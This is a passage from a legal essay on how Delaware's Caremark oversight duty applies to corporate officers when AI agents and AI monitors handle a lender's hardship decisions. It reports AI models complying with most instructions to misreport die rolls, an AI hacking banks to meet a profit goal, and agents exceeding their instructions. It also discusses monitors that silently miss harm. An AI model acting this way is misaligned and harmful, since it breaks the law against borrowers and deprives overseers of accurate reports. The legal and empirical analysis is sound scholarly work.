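The hardest case is an officer who has only a general expectation of error, as anyone would about a system that makes 4,000 decisions a day. A claimant could say that the officer believed wrongful refusals were highly probable and deliberately dropped the breakdown to avoid learning of them. The defence would reply that the belief must concern something more specific, or everyone who runs a large operation without checking all of it would be wilfully blind. The defence probably has the better argument, because Pentalpha's belief was about the patent on one product and the Court wanted to limit the doctrine's scope. But that argument gets weaker with every complaint the officer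 hears about while the breakdown stays off.

If Kennedy is right that reasons matter, the officer would also want to show a respectable one, for example that the breakdown would have let managers browse borrowers' medical details. An email from the time giving that reason would be far more convincing than the officer's recollection in court.

### Agents that nobody approved

An officer may also not know which agents the company is using. Suppose one of the lender's reviewers finds the daily files tedious and quietly gives them to an AI agent on a personal account. The officer then wrongly believes that a person is checking those decisions.

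Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that officers ought to know about harm from unapproved AI agents even when they are unaware that the agents are in use. They say that most organisations now have unapproved agents at work, and that directors must inform themselves about the company's affairs and maintain systems that report serious risks. They also rely on a principle from negligence law that a person need only foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it comes about. In their view, published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have made this kind of harm foreseeable for every company that deploys an agent.

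This argument is persuasive about the general risk, because an officer at a lender can hardly claim never to have considered that staff might use unapproved agents. It is less persuasive about the reviewer. If officers ought to know that staff may do this, they ought to look for it, for example by asking staff and checking what outside software connects to the company's systems. But if a sensible search misses someone using an agent on a personal phone at home, the officer's ignorance may be innocent.

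Blycha and colleagues give no figures for how common unapproved agents are. They propose their own legal and technical system for registering agents, so they have a reason to see the problem as large. The authorities they cite from Australia, the UK and Delaware do not all apply the same standard.

### Cheating through a machine

Wilful blindness assumes that people sometimes arrange things so that they can deny responsibility later. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments testing a closely related prediction, that people would cheat more if they could get a machine to do it without telling it exactly how.

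In the first study, 597 Americans each saw ten die rolls and earned between one and six cents per roll, depending on the number they reported. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others delegated the reporting to a simple program. Some wrote a rule for each possible roll, some chose a set of honest or dishonest examples to train the program, and some set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and about half did.

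In both studies, about 95% of people who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who wrote rules, 50% of those who chose training examples and 15% of those who set the dial. The odds of cheating with training examples or the dial, compared with rules or self-reporting, were 12.6 times higher in the first study and 20.1 times higher in the second. Any dial setting short of full accuracy counted as at least partial cheating, so the roughly 85% counted as cheating with the dial include people who moved it only slightly.

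The dial is the closest of the three to how an officer might instruct an agent. A chief risk officer would not write a rule to refuse sick people with two jobs, but might tell the agent to keep the cost of hardship relief within a budget and leave the method to the software. The people in the experiment probably knew what they were asking for. When Köbis and colleagues showed the training examples to a separate group, most correctly predicted what the program would do. But the participants could avoid putting the request into words, which would leave a court with less evidence of what they knew.

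Ordinary written instructions had a smaller effect. When 390 people wrote instructions for both human and AI agents, about a quarter asked for some dishonesty, and there was no evidence that they asked for more of it from machines than from people. In a later experiment on declaring income for tax, participants intended machine agents to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents to declare 85.0%.

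The human and AI agents differed far more in how often they obeyed. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the instructions to cheat fully on the die rolls, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. About half of the human agents refused, although they would have earned more by complying. The most effective way to reduce the models' cheating was to end the instructions with an explicit ban on misreporting. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so these rates may not apply to current agents. But they show that a lender that replaces its caseworkers with AI agents might also lose staff who would refuse an improper instruction.

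These numbers are hard to apply to executives. Participants could earn at most 60 cents from the ten rolls, and they had no colleagues to answer to, no lawyers and no career at risk. An executive has much more to gain or lose from cheating. The experiments also tested dishonesty for personal profit, whereas many oversight failures involve neglect. The results give good reason to think that the way people instruct a machine affects what they are willing to ask of it, but they can't be used to estimate how many officers would take advantage. Köbis and colleagues advise against interfaces that make it easier to claim ignorance of how a machine will interpret an instruction. They also note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

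### Who gets the blame

Deniability helps an officer only if others accept it, and they sometimes do even when no machine is involved. *Blame the Machine?*, a study of personnel decisions, cites earlier experiments in which people affected by a decision blamed the person who carried it out instead of the person responsible for it.

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested whether delegating to a machine shields people from punishment more than delegating to a person. Participants solved ten logic puzzles and then chose whether to submit their own results or hand the task to an agent, either another participant or an algorithm that performed as well as the people in the room. The outcome determined someone else's pay, and that person could then reward or punish the participant who had made the choice. The type of agent made no difference when the outcome was good, but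 when it was bad, delegators were treated more leniently if the agent was a machine. Participants do not seem to have expected this, as they were no more willing to delegate to the algorithm than to a person.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse. In four studies with 1,801 participants in total, people read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The story did not indicate which member was at fault. Participants held the human teammate more responsible when the other member was an AI system than when it was a person, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. They did so even when they imagined themselves as the teammate, probably because they saw the AI as having less freedom to act. The researchers did not register their plans in advance,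 which leaves more room for chance findings, but the effect appeared in all four studies.

The results may differ because the human's role differed. In the puzzle experiment, the delegator handed over the whole task, whereas the bank employee worked on the loans alongside the AI. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) also suggests that people put more blame on the person or system that acts. When one party set a goal of making money and the other decided to hack banks to achieve it, participants blamed the hacker more, whether human or AI. Supervision has been studied less, but Feier and colleagues cite research by Shank and others in which people who monitored an AI system received less blame than people working without one.

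These participants reacted to short stories or small payments rather than to a real executive, while a court hears evidence about what an officer knew and applies a legal test. The results may therefore be a better guide to how customers, journalists or colleagues would react than to how a court would rule. At the lender, the chief risk officer is more like the person who delegated the puzzles, and a reviewer is more like the bank employee. If the findings carry over, people would blame the officer less than if caseworkers had made the same mistakes, and would be harder on a reviewer who let through one of the bad refusals among the day's 40 files.

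## The oversight duty of officers in Delaware and its bad-faith test

A court deciding whether the chief risk officer breached the oversight duty would first ask in which state the lender is incorporated. American courts generally apply that state's law to claims against directors and officers, even if the company's offices and customers are elsewhere. More than half of large listed American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so we will assume the lender is too.

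Delaware's Court of Chancery hears these claims without a jury. Its judges, a chancellor and several vice chancellors, write long opinions that judges elsewhere borrow from. *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Laster, 2023), the court's main ruling on officers, cites bankruptcy judges who looked to Delaware law when deciding claims against officers of companies from Florida and California. *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, reports that other states have lately tried to attract Delaware's companies by arguing that Delaware is not friendly enough to directors.

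### Five cases about boards

Delaware's courts developed the duty in cases about directors. In 1963 the state's Supreme Court held that directors had to act on signs of wrongdoing but did not have to set up "a corporate system of espionage" to look for it unless they had cause for suspicion.

The Court of Chancery changed this in 1996. Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million after investigations into its payments to doctors who referred patients to it, and shareholders sued the directors. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement and restated the law in his opinion. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has reporting systems that give senior managers and the board timely, accurate information. But he would hold them liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as making no attempt to have a reporting system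 at all. He admitted that this test was demanding, but thought it served shareholders because capable people would otherwise be less willing to join boards. *Duty of Oversight* (Ervine, 2026) quotes his description of such a claim, which lawyers have since called a Caremark claim, as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

*Stone v. Ritter* (2006) concerned AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after failing to report suspicious transactions. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach and set out two routes to liability, which Laster calls information-systems claims and red-flags claims. In the first, the directors "utterly failed" to put any reporting system or controls in place. In the second, they had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, typically by ignoring its warnings. The AmSouth directors won. The bank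 had a system, and its failure to catch the problem did not make them liable.

For years afterwards, almost any reporting system seemed to be enough. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that the system had to cover the risks that matter most. Blue Bell, which made only ice cream, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead because directors must at least try to set up board-level monitoring of "mission critical" risks.

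Two years later, the Court of Chancery applied this to Boeing, whose 737 MAX aircraft had crashed twice, killing 346 people. According to *Red Flags Everywhere!* by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the plaintiffs alleged that the company had no formal system for monitoring safety and did not regularly bring safety issues to the board. The court let the claim proceed, and the parties settled. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, records that the directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million and that the board gained a new committee on aerospace safety.

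Treating hardship borrowers lawfully is probably mission critical for a lender, since a regulator could restrict its business for failing to do so. If the lender's board never discussed the subject, *Marchand* would be an unfavorable precedent for the directors. The case offers less guidance on the managers who had the contamination reports and did not pass them on, although their position is closer to the chief risk officer's.

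### Why carelessness is not enough

Both kinds of Caremark claim require bad faith. Laster explains that Allen's opinion left room for liability based on the duty of care (how carefully a person acts), but later judges based oversight liability only on the duty of loyalty, which requires a person to act in what they believe to be the company's interests. Someone who knowingly neglects their job breaches that duty even if they gain nothing from it.

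Zurn explains that directors act in bad faith only if they know they are not doing their duty. Gross negligence is not enough, even though Delaware defines it as conduct close to recklessness. The court presumes good faith, so the shareholder has to supply facts that suggest otherwise.

Suppose the chief risk officer learns that the agent is refusing borrowers on sick leave from two employers, asks the vendor for a correction, and never checks whether it worked. That may be careless, but it is an attempt to deal with the problem. If the officer instead decides to leave the agent alone until after the annual results because a correction would cost money, that looks like a knowing failure, even though the borrowers suffer equally in both cases.

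Zurn also distinguishes business risk from legal risk. If the agent grants too many payment pauses and the lender loses money, judges will be very reluctant to second-guess how managers handled it. If the agent refuses relief that the law requires, managers have less discretion, because no one may knowingly let the company break the law to save money.

### What McDonald's established about officers

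David Fairhurst was the global head of human resources at McDonald's from 2015 to 2019. Shareholders alleged that he had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself. He asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that only directors owed an oversight duty.

Laster accepted in January 2023 that no Delaware court had expressly held that officers owe a duty of oversight, but he rejected the argument that they don't. A board that meets perhaps six to ten times a year depends on officers for information, so officers must have systems for collecting it. The Delaware Supreme Court had already held in 2009 that officers owe the same duties as directors. Officers are also agents in the legal sense and must pass on relevant facts. Finally, a board must be able to hold an officer to account. Laster expects that if an officer told the directors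 that collecting information and reporting problems was not part of the job, they would quickly correct this view or find someone else.

The duty has two parts, matching the two kinds of claim. An officer must try in good faith to set up information systems, and must deal with red flags or report them upward. Both parts normally apply only within the officer's own area, so the finance chief, not the head of sales, is responsible for financial reporting. The area of a chief executive or chief compliance officer is probably the whole company, though the board can set different boundaries. A sufficiently prominent red flag may also require an officer to report a problem in someone else's area, and an officer can't ignore credible information that the company is breaking the law just because it falls outside their own.

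At the lender, the head of operations might own the hardship process, the technology chief might run the agent, and the chief risk officer might approve its limits. Each could say that finding wrongful refusals was another officer's job. Under Laster's reasoning, a clear report of unlawful refusals would defeat that excuse for any of them. The excuse would work better for an officer who had failed to set up a reporting system, because the duty to build information systems depends more closely on the scope of the officer's job. MoFo's advice that companies assign ownership of AI systems would therefore help a court as well as a board.

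For a red-flags claim to survive, the shareholder must plead facts that support three inferences:

1. The officer knew of evidence of misconduct.
2. The officer consciously failed to act on it.
3. The failure was sustained, systematic or striking enough to amount to bad faith.

The McDonald's shareholders could point to many facts to support their case. Workers had filed coordinated harassment complaints with a federal agency in 2016 and 2018, walked out in more than 30 cities and later held a one-day strike in ten cities. Fairhurst ran the department responsible, so it was reasonable to infer that he knew about this. Former managers said that the department had ignored complaints and that staff feared retaliation. More than 30 employees allegedly saw Fairhurst pull a colleague onto his lap at a party in November 2018. The company gave him a final warning and withheld half his target bonus,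 then dismissed him a year later.

Fairhurst's own conduct makes the case an imperfect guide to other officers. If he was harassing staff, he had an obvious motive for ignoring harassment, and that made bad faith easier to infer. The chief risk officer has no comparable motive for letting an agent refuse sick borrowers, although a bonus tied to the cost of relief might come close. Laster also noted that Fairhurst had joined efforts to address harassment in 2019, including better training and a complaints hotline, so the claim might not cover that period.

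The shareholders also argued that Fairhurst's oversight was inadequate. Laster rejected this because an oversight claim against an officer requires bad faith, as it does against a director. The law therefore sets a higher standard for officers than it enforces with damages. As an agent, an officer must tell the board relevant facts that they know or should know. A board could therefore justly dismiss a chief risk officer for missing a fault that a competent person would have found, yet have no oversight claim against them.

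Some critics think even this goes too far. Bainbridge (2023), in *Delaware Court's McDonald's Opinion*, thinks *Caremark* was wrong from the outset and that extending it to officers therefore adds to the mistake.

### The claim belongs to the company

The court dismissed the claim against Fairhurst five weeks later. An oversight claim belongs to the company, so a shareholder who wants to bring it must first demand that the board sue, or show that a demand would be futile. The McDonald's shareholders had made no demand.

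Duane Morris (2023), another law firm, sets out the test for futility. At least half the board would have to be unable to judge the demand impartially, because each of those directors:

- gained a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct;
- faces a substantial likelihood of liability; or
- is not independent of someone in either position.

The shareholders argued that nine directors could not fairly judge the claim against Fairhurst because they faced liability for the same failures. On 1 March, Laster held that the complaint did not show that those directors had ignored the warnings or responded in bad faith, so the shareholders had no reason to bypass the board. Laster (2023) dismissed the claim against Fairhurst the same day in *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1*.

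The law firm Simpson Thacher suggested in *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit on Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) that this left the January ruling's weight as precedent uncertain. Duane Morris thought it did not diminish the ruling.

Oddly, the demand rule makes it harder for a shareholder to sue an officer who successfully hides a problem from the board. Suppose the chief risk officer knows about the unlawful refusals and conceals them. The directors then have a good defence, because nobody told them. But if they face no liability, they can usually judge a demand impartially, so the shareholder cannot bypass them.

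Laster treats the demand rule as the proper restraint on these suits. In his view, the board should normally decide whether to sue an officer, and it may reasonably think firing the officer is enough. If the company goes bankrupt, however, a trustee takes over its claims, needs no permission from the old board and has no past ties to the officers. Most earlier claims about officers' oversight arose this way. In one, concerning Tower Air, the airline's safety director had allegedly told officers about maintenance problems and they did nothing. A federal appeals court thought bad faith was the only explanation for such passivity. The chief risk officer may therefore have most to fear from the lender's collapse, or from new directors with no reason to protect the previous management.

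### What a company can shield an officer from

Delaware lets a company use its charter to protect its leaders from paying damages for careless conduct. Directors have had this protection since the 1980s. The legislature extended it to officers in August 2022, but only for direct suits, in which shareholders sue over harm to themselves, as *Closing Delaware's Liability Donut Hole* (2023) explains. Section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* excludes from this protection any claim against an officer "by or in the right of the corporation", which means the company's own suits and derivative suits, which shareholders bring on its behalf. No clause can protect anyone from liability for disloyalty, bad faith or a knowing violation of the law.

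| Claim | Can the charter protect a director? | Can it protect an officer? |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness, in a direct suit | Yes | Yes |
| Carelessness, in a derivative suit or one by the company | Yes | No |
| Oversight failure in bad faith | No | No |

The middle row could matter to the chief risk officer. A Caremark claim attacks a failure to monitor, but a shareholder might also call the decision to let the agent handle 4,000 requests a day with 40 checks grossly negligent. The charter could protect a director who approved that decision, but not the officer who proposed it. The shareholder would still have to satisfy the demand rule and show conduct close to recklessness, which would be hard if the officer had tested the agent and thought about the sample.

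Even in a direct suit, a chief risk officer may lack protection. According to JD Supra's *Amendment to Delaware Law Allows Corporations to Extend Liability Protections*, the officers eligible for protection include those in listed posts such as chief executive, chief financial officer and chief legal officer, but chief risk officer is not a listed post. Others qualify only if the company's public filings name them among its most highly paid executives, or if they have agreed in writing to count as officers.

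### Getting evidence before suing

A shareholder who wants to bypass the board must plead specific facts, usually before they can make the company hand over documents for the lawsuit. Stanisci's *Delaware Court of Chancery Reaffirms Bar Against Discovery to Plead Demand Futility* describes how strictly the court applies this rule. In June 2025, Zurn refused to let Boeing's shareholders use documents already exchanged between the parties in a related federal case. Their main source of documents was instead section 220 of Delaware's company law, which lets shareholders inspect certain company records before they sue.

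The legislature narrowed that right in March 2025. It now mainly covers formal documents such as the charter, recent financial statements, board and committee minutes, and material the board received. The shareholder must state a proper purpose, describe the records with reasonable precision and show that they relate to that purpose. A court can order substitutes if the company never kept basic records such as minutes. To get anything else, a shareholder must show a compelling need and provide clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are necessary.

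These limits matter more in a case against an officer than in one against the board. Minutes and board papers are good evidence of what directors knew, but a caseworker's email to the chief risk officer, the agent's logs and the record of who opened the dashboard would usually fall outside the list. The shareholder might know that such evidence probably exists but be unable to get it in time to plead a claim. The board or a bankruptcy trustee could see all of it.

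### Large settlements and a recent defeat

Caremark claims are hard to win, but the few that survive can produce large payments. On 16 July 2025, a trial began in which shareholders sought $8 billion from Meta's directors and officers over repeated violations of Facebook users' privacy. In a CLS Blue Sky Blog post, Yehonatan Shiman describes it as perhaps the first trial of a Caremark claim involving a public company director. The parties settled the next day, before Mark Zuckerberg testified, for a sum later disclosed as $190 million. The court therefore never decided what the defendants had known or whether they had acted in bad faith.

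In 2026 the Court of Chancery had another Boeing case before it. Shareholders had sued 25 current and former directors and officers after a panel called a door plug blew off one of the company's aircraft at 15,000 feet in January 2024. The panel came off because workers had removed four bolts during a repair and not replaced them. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in 'Repeat Offender' Suit* (2026) described the case as an opportunity to expand directors' liability, since Boeing had already promised reforms after two earlier crashes.

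Zurn dismissed the complaint in August. The reforms helped the defendants, because the board now discussed safety at every meeting and its safety committee had met at least 23 times in about two and a half years. The shareholders had used the records of those meetings to fill 95 pages of their complaint with alleged red flags. Zurn quoted the defence's line that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", and refused to treat thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty.

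A red flag, on Zurn's account, must make the need to act so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. The alleged warnings fell short in several ways:

- Some described general business problems, such as an inexperienced workforce after the pandemic.
- Some were too vague. The directors knew that the aviation regulator had sent letters of investigation, but the shareholders did not show that they knew the letters concerned missing records of removed parts.
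- Some had no connection with the accident, such as reports of debris left inside aircraft.
- Some concerned problems that managers were already trying to fix. Workers had been wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, and a 2023 report admitted that efforts to stop this had brought no meaningful improvement. Zurn still saw a risk under management, not one that the board had ignored.

The last point would help the lender's directors considerably. If they received quarterly reports that unlawful refusals were steady while the vendor worked on a correction, they could probably argue that they were overseeing a known problem. The argument would weaken if the reports showed plainly that the lender was breaking the law and that the vendor was not really working on a correction.

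The ruling is less informative about officers. The shareholders had made the same claims against 13 of them, arguing that there was "no daylight" between their failures and the directors'. Zurn found that the directors did not face a substantial likelihood of liability, so the board could decide for itself whether to sue the officers. Zurn therefore dismissed those claims without examining what any officer knew. Fairhurst's case ended the same way. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* includes officers in its title, but the claims against them failed because of the demand rule, not a new definition of bad faith.

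These cases concerned ice cream, aircraft and harassment, not AI. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reported on 14 May that no Delaware court had yet decided a Caremark claim over a failure to oversee AI risk, and no such decision appears to have followed. Any account of how the court would treat the lender's agent is therefore a prediction from these earlier cases.

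### What happens to premise 3

Premise 3 of the four-step argument, that the law does not reduce an officer's responsibility when the officer knows less, is mostly wrong for red-flags claims in Delaware. If nobody notices the agent's unlawful refusals, the claimant has no ignored email to produce in court and can't show that the officer knew of any misconduct. The officer's written duties may be the same as before, but the officer is less likely to have to pay for breaching them.

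Showing that the officer should have known would not help the claimant much either. A statistician might call the daily sample of 40 too small, and that criticism could matter a great deal under a rule of ordinary care, such as Australia's. In a Caremark claim, however, the officer can reply that the lender had a reporting system and that the officer honestly thought it adequate. That reply fails only if the claimant can show that the officer knew the sample was nearly useless and kept it for show.

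Under the information-systems claim, an officer can be liable even if they didn't know about the harm. Suppose the chief risk officer launches the agent without arranging any sampling, complaint review or reports, knowing that this was their job. They could be liable for consciously making no effort to find out about wrongful refusals, even if they never learn of one. *Stone* also covers officers who have a dashboard but deliberately stop looking at it, knowing that monitoring it is part of their job. Forgetting to open it for a month would probably be carelessness rather than bad faith.

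Delaware law therefore requires little more of an officer than an honest attempt to stay informed. That requirement still applies when an agent replaces caseworkers, but the officer can learn much less from a weak, though equally honest, attempt. An officer who reads a daily sample, follows up complaints and acts on clear warnings has probably done enough to avoid liability, even if the agent wrongly refuses eight borrowers a day for a year. This conclusion could change if the agent's records and automated alerts give the officer more warnings than the caseworkers did.

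## Warning signs and reliance when AI produces the information

Software may now select which warnings reach an officer. Suppose the lender adds a second AI system, the monitor, to check the first. It reads each day's 4,000 decisions, flags refusals that look unlawful, sorts incoming complaints, and writes a weekly report for the chief risk officer and a quarterly one for the board. Staff check whatever it flags. But both systems wrongly treat borrowers on sick leave from two employers as ineligible for relief, so the agent keeps refusing eight of them a day and the monitor's reports show no unlawful refusals.

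The officer used to have too little information. Now there is a report that covers every file and is wrong.

### Matera's argument

Pierluigi Matera, in *Algorithmic Oversight*, considers how Delaware's oversight duty applies when software produces the information that directors and officers depend on. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The legal standard does not change. A claimant still has to show bad faith.
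2. If software fails to detect a problem, no warning appears, and nobody can consciously disregard a warning that never appeared.
3. Evidence that the monitoring software is itself malfunctioning is a warning, which Matera calls a "second-order" red flag.
4. So a director or officer who receives such evidence and does nothing may be acting in bad faith, even if they know of no actual wrongdoing.

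The standard is very likely the same when AI produces the information. Petrin expects larger changes in the long run but agrees that AI has not yet transformed these duties, and Zurn applied the bad-faith test to Boeing's directors in August without softening it.

The point about missing warnings is also sound, but it applies only to a red-flags claim. Under an information-systems claim, a court would ask how the lender came to depend on the monitor. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Matera writes that directors need not understand a model's inner workings, but must make a good-faith effort to design, validate and supervise the system in light of its limits. The monitor's clean reports would be less help to a chief risk officer who switched it on, knew that nobody had tested it and never arranged a test.

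Treating a failing monitor as a warning matters most for the accountability gap because it changes what the claimant has to prove. It may be enough that the officer knew the lender's method of finding unlawful refusals had stopped working and did nothing about it, even if the officer knew nothing about sick borrowers. This weakens the rival prediction that officers become less liable as they know less, because an officer who no longer sees the decisions may still know a good deal about the monitor.

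Matera cites *Stone v. Ritter*, which he reads as basing liability on a failure to respond to repeated violations. But the directors won that case, and it better supports the point that a failed system does not prove bad faith. *Hughes v. Hu* (2020) is stronger support for his argument. Kandi Technologies, a maker of electric vehicle parts, had publicly admitted that its financial controls were weak, and its audit committee then met only rarely and briefly. Three years later the company had to restate its accounts. The Court of Chancery allowed the oversight claim to proceed.

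In the 2026 Boeing ruling, by contrast, Zurn did not infer bad faith from a lack of progress on a problem that managers were trying to fix. If the chief risk officer learns that the monitor is missing cases and asks the vendor to look into it, that may be enough to avoid a finding of bad faith.

### Drift, alert rates and complaints at the lender

One of Matera's examples is model drift, in which a system performs worse as conditions move away from those its builders expected. The monitor might have worked well when most borrowers had one employer, but less well once many had two or three.

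The lender could look for drift by planting 20 invented unlawful refusals among the real files each month and counting how many the monitor flags. Suppose it catches 90% of them at launch, or 18 in a typical month, and then one month it catches 16. A monitor that had not changed at all would do that badly or worse in about 13% of months:

P(16 or fewer out of 20, at 90% each) ≈ 0.13

An officer who does not act on that result has a reasonable excuse. But if the lender plants 100 files and the monitor catches only 70, chance no longer plausibly explains the misses, and an officer who reads the figure and does nothing is in a much worse position.

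However, planted files test only for faults that someone has thought of. The monitor has missed the borrowers with two employers since its first day, so its performance on them has not drifted.

Matera also thinks that falling alert rates can be as worrying as a spike. If the monitor's alerts drop from 50 a week to 20, the agent may have improved or the monitor may have stopped catching the agent's mistakes, and the officer can't tell which from the count alone. Elsewhere he lists "unexplained stability" in alert rates as a warning, so a rising, falling or level count might qualify. This is open to the objection Boeing's lawyers made about calling everything a red flag. Matera could probably answer it best by pointing to the word "unexplained". A falling count becomes a warning when an officer has seen it, has no explanation for it and does not ask for one.

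Finding an explanation need not take much effort. Suppose the agent refuses 1,000 requests in a day, eight of them unlawfully, and staff re-decide a random 400 of the refusals that the monitor let through. The sample has about a 98% chance of including at least one unlawful refusal, though staff might not recognise it.

Outside evidence that contradicts the monitor is the strongest of Matera's examples. Suppose the monitor reports no unlawful refusals in a month when the complaints team upholds 11 complaints from sick borrowers. Each upheld complaint shows that the agent unlawfully refused someone and that the monitor missed it, and the officer can see this without statistics. A regulator's letter could have the same effect if the officer knows what it is about. The shareholders in the Boeing case could not show such knowledge of the letters' contents.

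At the lender, the monitor that checks the refusals also sorts the complaints. If it finds nothing wrong with the refusals, it may file the borrowers' letters as routine disagreement, and then nothing contradicts its report. The complaints can warn the officer only if some of them arrive by a route that the monitor does not control.

Lawsuits against other companies may also be warnings. Petrin recounts that after a US jury found Meta and YouTube liable for designing addictive platforms, the Harvard law professor John Coates asked what the boards of Meta and Alphabet would do with that fact. In Petrin's view, harms that have already led to successful litigation should put managers on notice. If a court ruled that a rival lender's agent had unlawfully refused loans to people with several jobs, a chief risk officer who read the judgment would know what to look for. It is less certain that a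 Delaware court would call the judgment a red flag about the officer's own company. The Meta and YouTube example doesn't settle this, because that verdict concerned those companies' own products.

### Whether an officer would recognise a failing monitor

All these examples assume that the officer can tell what the evidence means. Bongiorno and colleagues point out that the opacity of AI systems makes internal monitoring harder and makes it harder to diagnose what went wrong after an incident. The chief risk officer might receive a drift statistic that alarms the data team but that nobody else understands. A red-flags claim requires a conscious failure to act, so an officer who honestly did not understand the warning has a good defence.

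A claimant could respond by citing *Wood v. Baum*, a 2008 Delaware case that Petrin quotes, in which the court referred to red flags "visible to the careful observer". That wording sounds like constructive knowledge, because a careful observer might have understood the statistic even if this officer did not. But a statistic that only a specialist can interpret would seldom make the need to act as clear as Zurn required in the Boeing case.

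Matera would address this difficulty by having the company make a manager clearly responsible for the monitoring system, periodically review the system's performance and limits, and give staff a credible way to escalate anomalies. Someone who understands the drift statistic would then have to explain it to the chief risk officer in plain words.

That advice is sensible, but as a basis for liability it makes the officer who best understands the monitor the easiest to sue. Matera observes that officers responsible for technology, compliance or risk often work closer to these systems than the board does, and he expects them to pass credible warnings upward. If the lender's technology chief interprets the drift chart correctly and keeps quiet, a claimant has a fairly strong case against the technology chief and a weak one against the chief risk officer, who never understood the chart.

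Concealing a problem is easier to judge than failing to understand it. *Directors' Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which the director who chairs the board's technology committee does not tell the board that an audit has found problems with an AI system. The board then approves a wider roll-out after a limited trial. The article uses the example to show how a shareholder might challenge the decision, but an officer who did the same in Delaware would be failing to report a known problem upward, and anyone could see that without understanding the software.

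### Better oversight or better paperwork

Matera thinks that if the standard stays the same, the proof will change. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, he expects courts to look for board minutes that show real discussion of AI risks, documented validation, periodic performance reviews, care in choosing and supervising vendors, and credible procedures for raising problems. The danger is that a company can produce all of this evidence without learning anything.

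Two lenders might use the same faulty monitor. At one, a committee receives a 60-page validation report each quarter and keeps minutes of its discussion, but nobody tests the monitor on a borrower with two employers. At the other, the chief risk officer spends Friday afternoons going through refused files with a former caseworker and writes nothing down. That officer is more likely than the committee to find the fault, but would have more trouble proving good faith.

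Delaware's limits on inspecting records before a suit add to the first lender's advantage, because a judge often has little to consider except minutes and board papers.

Matera anticipates part of this objection. He warns that a company that adopts AI tools without meaningful inquiry or documented review may appear to have abdicated oversight. He also expects AI systems to generate more detailed records, which could help either side depending on how people behaved. For instance, the lender's software might show that no one on the committee opened the validation report, though a shareholder would rarely see that record before suing.

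AI also makes good paperwork easier to produce. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, disclosed that it used AI to help prepare its own framework for examining banks' AI, and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text. A lender could produce validation reports and committee papers in the same way. A thick file would then be weaker evidence that anyone had thought about the problem. Judges could give more weight to what the lender did in response to its reviews. Pausing certain refusals after a bad test result, for example, is better evidence of good faith than the report that described the test.

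### Arguments for a heavier duty

Much of the writing on AI oversight is about boards. Petrin cites an exception, Matthew Gaske's *Corporate Officers' Fiduciary Duty to Monitor Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), whose title assigns the duty to officers. Focusing on officers suits the lender because its chief risk officer sees the monitor's output every week, while the board sees it four times a year.

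The oversight duty could most easily grow through "mission critical" risks. Matera accepts that AI can become critical when a company's compliance depends on it. *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) argues that the duty applies once AI becomes one of the systems a company uses to manage its material risks. Blycha and colleagues consider a company that runs its operations through agents but whose board has no system for learning about their risks. They compare that board with the ice cream company's board in *Marchand*. Petrin thinks this line of cases could make claims easier to bring where AI is central to the business.

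*Marchand* does not fit the lender very well, because the lender has a reporting system and its board receives the reports. A claimant would have to argue that a board has no real reporting system if its only information about hardship decisions comes from software. That argument is plausible if nobody ever tested the software, but much harder to make otherwise.

The law firm Fenwick's *AI in the Boardroom* compares AI with cybersecurity and argues that directors have similar duties to set up and monitor AI governance. The comparison is not encouraging for claimants, because the Court of Chancery dismissed oversight claims over data breaches at Marriott in 2021 and SolarWinds in 2022, although few people would deny that cybersecurity was important to both companies. But hackers caused those breaches, whereas the lender's own agent is breaking the law.

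Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act* that European AI legislation casts doubt on the reasons courts defer to directors. Delaware judges need not accept this argument. Replacing bad faith with carelessness as the test for oversight would probably require a Delaware Supreme Court decision or a new statute.

### Relying on software under section 141(e)

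Delaware law does not require directors to check everything themselves. Section 141(e) of its company law fully protects a director who relies in good faith on the company's records or on information from its officers, employees or board committees. The protection also covers reliance on information from anyone else, such as a lawyer or an accountant, if the company chose that person with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the matter is within their professional or expert competence.

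Petrin thinks that AI tools fall outside provisions of this kind. He adds that managers may not know how a tool's makers designed it and what data they used, whether it had accurate and complete information, or how it reached its answer, including any alternatives it considered. A director can ask a human expert such questions. He still uses the conditions for relying on experts as a guide to careful use of AI. Boards should use the output in good faith, ask only questions within the tool's competence and select the tool with reasonable care. They should also examine its answers critically against what they already know.

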